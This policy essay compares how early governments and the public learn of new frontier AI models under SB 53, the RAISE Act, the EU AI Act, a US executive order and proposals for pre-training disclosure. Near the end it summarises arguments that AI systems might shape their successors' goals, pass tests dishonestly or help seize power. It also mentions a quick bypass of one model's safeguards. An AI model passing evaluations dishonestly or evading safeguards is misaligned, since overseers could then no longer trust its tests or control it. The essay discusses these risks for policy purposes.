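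Laws take longest. California's legislators took up SB 53, a law on frontier AI, on 7 January 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The legislators had a head start because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill months before. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the vote, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

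| Who responds | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Federal IT staff | CISA's 2021 order on urgent patches | Two weeks allowed |
| Software makers | Project Zero's deadline for a fix | 90 days allowed |
| Hospitals | Windows patch before WannaCry, 2017 | Many had not finished after 59 days |
| US agencies | Designing a scheme for testing AI models, 2026 | 60 days |
| Education ministry | England's first statement on generative AI, 2023 | 17 weeks |
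| City school system | New York's replacement for its ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Four and a half months |
| State legislature | California's SB 53, from introduction to force | Just under a year |
| European Union | AI Act, from proposal in April 2021 to force in August 2024 | Three years and three months |

These times are only rough guides to how much notice each body needs. The education officials could try ChatGPT while they wrote, and would probably have been slower with only a description of it. But there was little urgency about the EU's law until ChatGPT came out. The differences between the rows are still too large for these circumstances to explain. Notice of a single model will never be early enough for a new law, so legislators need to know about the trend in capabilities or pass rules that cover models not yet built.

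### What the existing arrangements give

The table shows how long before a release each arrangement lets anyone outside the company know.

| Arrangement | Who hears | Days before release | Does it cover models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, finished August 2026 | US government | 0 to 30 before outside partners get the model | Unclear |
| California's SB 53, public report | Everyone | 0 or more | No |
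| California's SB 53, summaries of internal risk | A state office | No fixed number | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Everyone, and a state office | As in California | Only in the summaries to the state |
| EU notification duty | European Commission | No fixed number, but possibly before training ends | Unclear |
| OpenAI's statement on GPT-6 Astra | Everyone | 27 | OpenAI chose to make it |

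The US scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models have hacking skills advanced enough to be covered. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

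Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and a company that hands its model over the day before its first partners get it has still followed the order. Trump also ruled out using the scheme to require licences or permission. But the public may get the model long after the first partners do, which gives the government more warning before public release. If Anthropic had followed the scheme with Claude Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model 30 days before the partners and 93 days before a model of that class reached the general public.

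The government nearly asked for more time. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, explains that Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. That draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, while CISA allowed about 14 days to install an existing patch. In 30 days, the government can find some flaws and warn the software makers, but many fixes will not be ready.

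The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A big developer might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risk. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that addresses the first problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA a covered model before its first release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate it, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model.

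Neither California nor New York guarantees the public advance notice of a new frontier model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model, and New York's lawmakers copied that rule when they amended the RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what the report must contain, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report helps people decide whether to trust a model, but they can't use it to prepare for a release if it comes out at the same time.

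The EU's duty can start much earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Training on this scale takes so much planning that a company usually knows before the run ends. For a run of three to four months, the Commission could hear two to three months before the model is finished. But it learns little from the notification, because the threshold is low enough that nearly every frontier model passes it. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, subject to confidentiality, but no deadline guarantees the public early notice.

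OpenAI gave the public more notice of GPT-6 Astra than any of these laws required. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "critical" capability, the highest level on its own risk scale (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began giving the model to selected customers on 3 September. Everyone had 27 days to install outstanding patches and check their backups, though a small software firm still couldn't use the model to test its own code.

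The Astra statement also shows that a company can be right to warn before it is sure. OpenAI hedged its warning, which turned out to be right 25 days later. The warning named the kind of danger without explaining how to cause it, and would have done little harm if wrong. This is only one case, however, and the next company with such a model may stay quiet.

### Models that stay inside the company

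Most of these arrangements depend on a release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act as first signed, and a bill in the US Congress. They argue that lawmakers borrowed their assumptions from product safety, where a maker develops a product, sells it, and only then exposes people to risk. But an AI company can use a model for months to write code or run experiments without ever selling it.

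The bill in Congress is the clearest example of weak coverage of internal use. It would let regulators demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and they could act against it only if it released the system to outsiders. The EU's act may cover some internal use, because it applies to systems a company puts into service for itself, but nobody has tested the limits of its research exemption. California and New York explicitly mention internal use, but they leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined, and neither state can independently verify what a company reports.

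Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model has no release date or fixed version, so staff can keep changing it. A company may assess its model in January and have a rather different one by March. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans to regulators before they start trials.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar complaint about the June order in *Under the Radar*, calling the gap the "undisclosed-models loophole". The government could stop Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5, but they could still use a stronger successor that officials didn't know existed. If a foreign government stole such a model, it would have better hacking tools than the American agencies defending against it. Officials also know very little about Safe Superintelligence,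 a company run by one of OpenAI's co-founders, because it has never released a model.

The institute concedes that the order lets companies ask for a ruling on models "under development", though it is unclear whether the government would get access to them. It offers the administration three options:

- interpret the existing voluntary scheme so that it covers internal models
- require companies to hand over a model as soon as it matches or beats their best on the government's test
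- have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including test scores and the computing power they devote to them

Under the last option, the government's notice depends on how often companies report. California already requires large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York will require one every three months once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Suppose a model stays internal for L weeks before its release and reports fall every R weeks, with no connection between the two. The average notice is

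L − R/2 weeks if L is at least R, or L²/(2R) weeks if L is shorter

In the shorter case, some models come out before any report is due, which brings the average down.

| Time the model stays internal | Report every three months | Report every month | Report on the first day of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10 days on average, and none about half the time | 27 days on average | 42 days |
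| 15 weeks | 60 days on average | 90 days on average | 105 days |

Mythos Preview must have spent at least six weeks in internal use. With quarterly summaries, officials would have had roughly even odds of hearing about such a model before the public did. These figures overstate how useful the summaries would be, because they assume that the company assesses the model at once and describes its new abilities. In practice, a company might say little more than that it considers the risk low.

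Reports work better when a new model triggers them than when they follow a calendar. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two, with new benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It also recommends that companies state how their internal models differ from the public ones in important fields, including any sudden improvement in hacking.

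Charnock and colleagues accept that rivals could learn of a new pretraining run from such disclosures well before release, and that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could make rivals speed up. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

Auditors may soon see internal models earlier than most regulators do. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities during training as well as deployment, and for an outside auditor to check that the monitoring works. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.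 But the accord does not require an auditor who finds a startling new ability during training to warn anyone outside the company.

### Should governments hear alone?

Officials can act on early notice of a model while keeping it secret. An NSA analyst with early access can use the model to find a flaw in common software and tell the maker, which can then release a patch without explaining how the flaw was found. Trump's order created a clearinghouse for this kind of work and told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A hospital can therefore benefit without being told about the model. Telling only officials also keeps the news from attackers and, if the officials are discreet, from rival companies.

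Most people outside government can't prepare for a model they don't know exists. Head teachers can't change how pupils are assessed, researchers can't check the company's claims, firms can't train staff, and voters can't ask candidates how they would respond to it. Many of these people also take longer to respond than a federal IT department, so a rule that gives the government 30 days' notice and the public none gives the most notice to some of the people who can respond fastest.

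In the US, even the rules are secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework, although only its tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and on 4 August officials went over the finished version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process, researchers and American allies would have to guess at its contents. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.

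The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the president to publish the framework in a letter of 9 September that it led with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Another 26 organisations signed, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but said it has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the reviews. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules.

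The letter's request is modest, since publishing the framework would not give anyone advance notice of a particular model. It would tell a bank or a state government whether it could expect to become a trusted partner, and how long before a release officials normally start their tests. It would also let outsiders judge whether the reviews are any good. The government has a fair reason to keep the test itself secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to score just below the threshold, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure.

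Outsiders currently can't tell which models the government has seen. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results of a review, or say that one took place, though Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra and found the process productive. Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August, thirty days before Astra's rollout, so a full 30-day review under it would have had to start that day.

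Telling the government also helps only if someone there can use the information. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, now called CAISSI, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of a November 2026 Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let politicians alter or suppress its results.

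Notice to the government and notice to the public can carry different information. The government could get the model and its full test results, while the public gets an announcement that the model exists, the fields in which it is unusually strong, and its earliest possible release date. OpenAI's statement on Astra came close to this. Such an announcement would help rivals plan a little, but attackers would learn little from it that they wouldn't learn on release day.

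### Telling people before training begins

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests starting earlier still. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did so, and to give governments any details too sensitive for the public. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, worked out what they could disclose before a large run begins:

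- when they expect training to start and end
- how much compute they expect to use, and where
- what kinds of data they will use, such as biological sequences
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it may approach a danger threshold
- how they will protect the model from theft and monitor it during training
- who will test it, and how many weeks the testers will have

A public announcement at the start of training is the only proposal here that gives schools about as much time as they took in 2023. If the run lasts three to four months and the company then uses the model internally for at least six weeks, the announcement comes about four and a half to five and a half months before release. Belfield names schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers among those who could use the dates. Testers could also book staff for the week training ends, which might speed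 up testing.

He thinks a regulator can check the items against one another. Compute, training time and the amount of data should be roughly in proportion, and together they should fit the capability the company predicts. If a company announces an enormous run but predicts a mediocre model, the regulator has reason to ask questions. This check works less well for particular skills, because scaling laws predict average error far better than they predict ability in hacking or virology. A school would know when to expect a better model but have only a vague idea of what it could do, so it would have to start with general preparations and add detail once the company had test results.

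Belfield doesn't expect the paperwork to be a burden, since companies already have this information by the time they start a run. He takes commercial objections more seriously, because a rival that knows when training ends may rush to release first, and compute figures reveal something about costs. He suggests weighing these drawbacks against the public benefit item by item, and giving anything too sensitive to publish only to governments. Public disclosure also has a legal advantage over private deals, since competitors who share such plans with each other may break competition law.

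He also claims that early notice would prevent overreaction. Without it, he writes, governments could have scrambled to respond and even imposed "miscalibrated clampdowns". He presents this as a danger, not a measured effect. New York City's ban on ChatGPT fits his account reasonably well. The June 2026 order against Anthropic does not, because no forecast made before training could have included the jailbreak that prompted it.

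Early notice could also cause an overreaction. Opponents would have months to demand that the government stop a run, using a forecast that might be wrong. Some of them might be right, and a government that avoids the argument by refusing to hear about a run is hardly better prepared. Still, a company that announces its plans takes on a political risk that a secretive rival avoids, so companies probably won't keep disclosing their plans unless all of them have to. President Biden ordered companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order.

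### Release as a form of warning

Companies can also warn people about future models by releasing current ones. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, that a gradual series of stronger systems gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its good and bad sides, adapt the economy and write regulation. Society would then not have to get everything right the first time, as it might if one very powerful system appeared suddenly.

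ChatGPT gives the argument for gradual release some support, since people had three and a half months to practice with it before GPT-4 came out. But OpenAI published its essay while it was still keeping GPT-4 secret. Gradual release gives less warning than it seems to if the company already has a more advanced model and does not say so.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 AI Futures Notes post by a writer at the AI Futures Project, which also published Kokotajlo's case for public reporting, takes the argument further. It advises against delaying a model's public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. It argues that otherwise the company's staff keep building the next model with the best tools while everyone else falls further behind, and society has less chance to understand and react.

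The argument rests mainly on a worry that AI systems, or a few people who control them, could seize power. If a company lets an AI do the research on its successor, that AI may shape the successor's goals. On this view, governments that require tests only before public release are testing too late, because by then the successor could pass dishonestly or be so useful that nobody wants to stop it. Laws in California, New York and the EU could even do harm if they delayed release without restricting internal use.

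The June order could delay notice to the public as a side effect. If a company finishes its model, waits 30 days for the government's review and only then announces it, the government gains 30 days, but the public hears 30 days later than it would have, while the company's staff use the model throughout. The company can avoid most of this delay by announcing the model when the review begins.

Releasing a dangerous model also gives it to people who would misuse it. Release gives useful notice of what the next model might do, but no warning time for abilities the released model already has. That is tolerable for essay writing, because schools can recover from a bad term, but not for help with making a biological weapon, since the first demonstration could be an attack. Outsiders can also use a released model to speed up their own AI research, or train cheaper models on its answers. The AI Futures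 post describes this acceleration as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early.

The post accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse over the first weeks or months. It finds the effect over one to five years less clear, because defenders also learn from using the model, and repeated delays can end in a large jump that nobody has practised for. It describes its conclusions as tentative.

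How long the delay can help depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber skills, so a company that withholds a hacking model gives defenders about that long before anyone can download something similar. In that time, a software maker can fix far more flaws with access to the model than without it. Giving selected partners early access is therefore a sensible use of the delay, though the AI Futures post objects that it misses most of the benefits of full release, including wide public awareness of what the model can do.

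Who should get notice, and how early, probably depends on the ability. People learn to deal with realistic fake pictures or automated homework mainly by meeting them, so there is little reason to hold those back for long. With hacking skills, defenders need a head start. The post notes that defence is probably harder in biology, but that refusing dangerous requests there hinders defenders less than it does in cybersecurity. This only helps if the refusals work, and Amazon found a way round Claude Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. A company that blocks a dangerous skill can still publish how well the model performs at it without safeguards, so that people know what to prepare for while the safeguards still hold.
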